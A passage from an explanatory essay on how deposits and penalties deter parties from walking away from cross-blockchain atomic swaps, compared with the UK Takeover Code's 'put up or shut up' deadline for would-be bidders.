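Xu and colleagues consider collateral from both parties, since Bob may withdraw too. In their model, with an exchange rate of 2 and Bob certain to lock his coins, a deposit worth 10 per cent of Alice's payment cuts the chance that she will want to withdraw at her last decision from about 15 per cent to about 7 per cent. If she is paying £100,000, the deposit costs her less than £3 in interest over two days, but she needs another £10,000 to put down. The parties also need an outside service to report events on one blockchain to the other, and that service may make mistakes or take bribes.

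Xue and Herlihy avoid the outside service by putting a deposit on each blockchain. They call the deposits premiums, but the deposits work as penalties because a party that completes the swap gets its money back. Suppose a party that has locked its coins should receive £1,000 if the other party then leaves. Bob deposits £1,000 on Alice's blockchain, and Alice deposits £2,000 on his.

If Alice locks her coins and Bob doesn't lock his, she receives his £1,000 deposit. If both lock their coins and Alice never reveals the secret, Bob receives her £2,000 deposit. But she also receives his £1,000, because the program on her blockchain can detect only that nobody collected her coins. Her deposit has to be twice as large as his so that Bob still gains £1,000 overall.

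However, someone has to make the first deposit. If Alice pays in her £2,000 and Bob then does nothing, her deposit stays locked until it expires, while he watches the market with no deposit of his own at risk. Xue and Herlihy suggest building up the deposits in rounds, so that a small one protects a larger one. If each deposit can protect a hundred times its own value, £10 protects £1,000, which protects £100,000.

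Two days' interest on a locked deposit of £2,000 is only about 55p, so the extra rounds probably cost more than the loss they guard against. Each round adds fees and waiting time, during which the agreed exchange rate can go out of date. *Grief-free Atomic Swaps*, a 2022 paper by Nadahalli, Khabbazian and Wattenhofer, points out that a premium may stay locked even longer than the coins it protects.

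Later designs are meant to use fewer steps. Singh and Mandal's *4-Swap* counts six transactions in Xue and Herlihy's swap and five in the grief-free one. Its own protocol needs only four, as many as an ordinary swap, because each party pays in its coins and its deposit together rather than in separate steps.

Mazumdar's Quick Swap shortens the wait by letting a party that no longer wants the trade cancel it, so that the other gets its coins back early. A party that lets the contracts run out instead of cancelling loses a deposit. The deposit discourages griefing but does less to keep a party from leaving when the price moves against it, since that party can still cancel.

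### Put up or shut up

In company takeovers, a rule can limit waiting without charging for it. A possible bidder may spend months deciding whether to make an offer. The shareholders have not promised to sell at a set price, so the bidder doesn't hold a call option. But the uncertainty can harm the target company by distracting its managers and leaving its staff and customers unsure who will own it.

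Rule 2.6 of the UK's Takeover Code, the "put up or shut up" rule, normally requires a bidder to announce a firm intention to make an offer, or say that it won't bid, by 5 p.m. on the 28th day after an announcement first names it. If it says it won't bid, the Code bars it from bidding for six months, with exceptions such as an invitation from the target's board. Before 2011 there was no automatic deadline, and a target that wanted one had to ask the Takeover Panel, which enforces the Code. The Panel changed the rule after the food company Kraft's long pursuit of the chocolate maker Cadbury.

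The bidder gives up its freedom to wait and must quickly spend money on advisers and financing. A cash bidder's adviser must also confirm that the bidder has enough money to pay. This confirmation gives the target some of the protection of collateral without requiring the bidder to deposit the whole price.

The rule gives the target's board some control over timing. The board can start the deadline running by naming the bidder, and the Panel normally extends it only if the board asks. In 2024 the mining company BHP was considering a bid of nearly £39 billion for its rival Anglo American. Anglo's board agreed to one extra week but refused to ask for more, and on the last day BHP dropped its plan to bid.

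A firm offer gives the shareholders an option. The Code allows a bidder to withdraw a firm offer only in limited circumstances, and an ordinary offer must stay open for at least 21 days. During that time the shareholders can watch the market and wait for a rival bid before deciding whether to sell.
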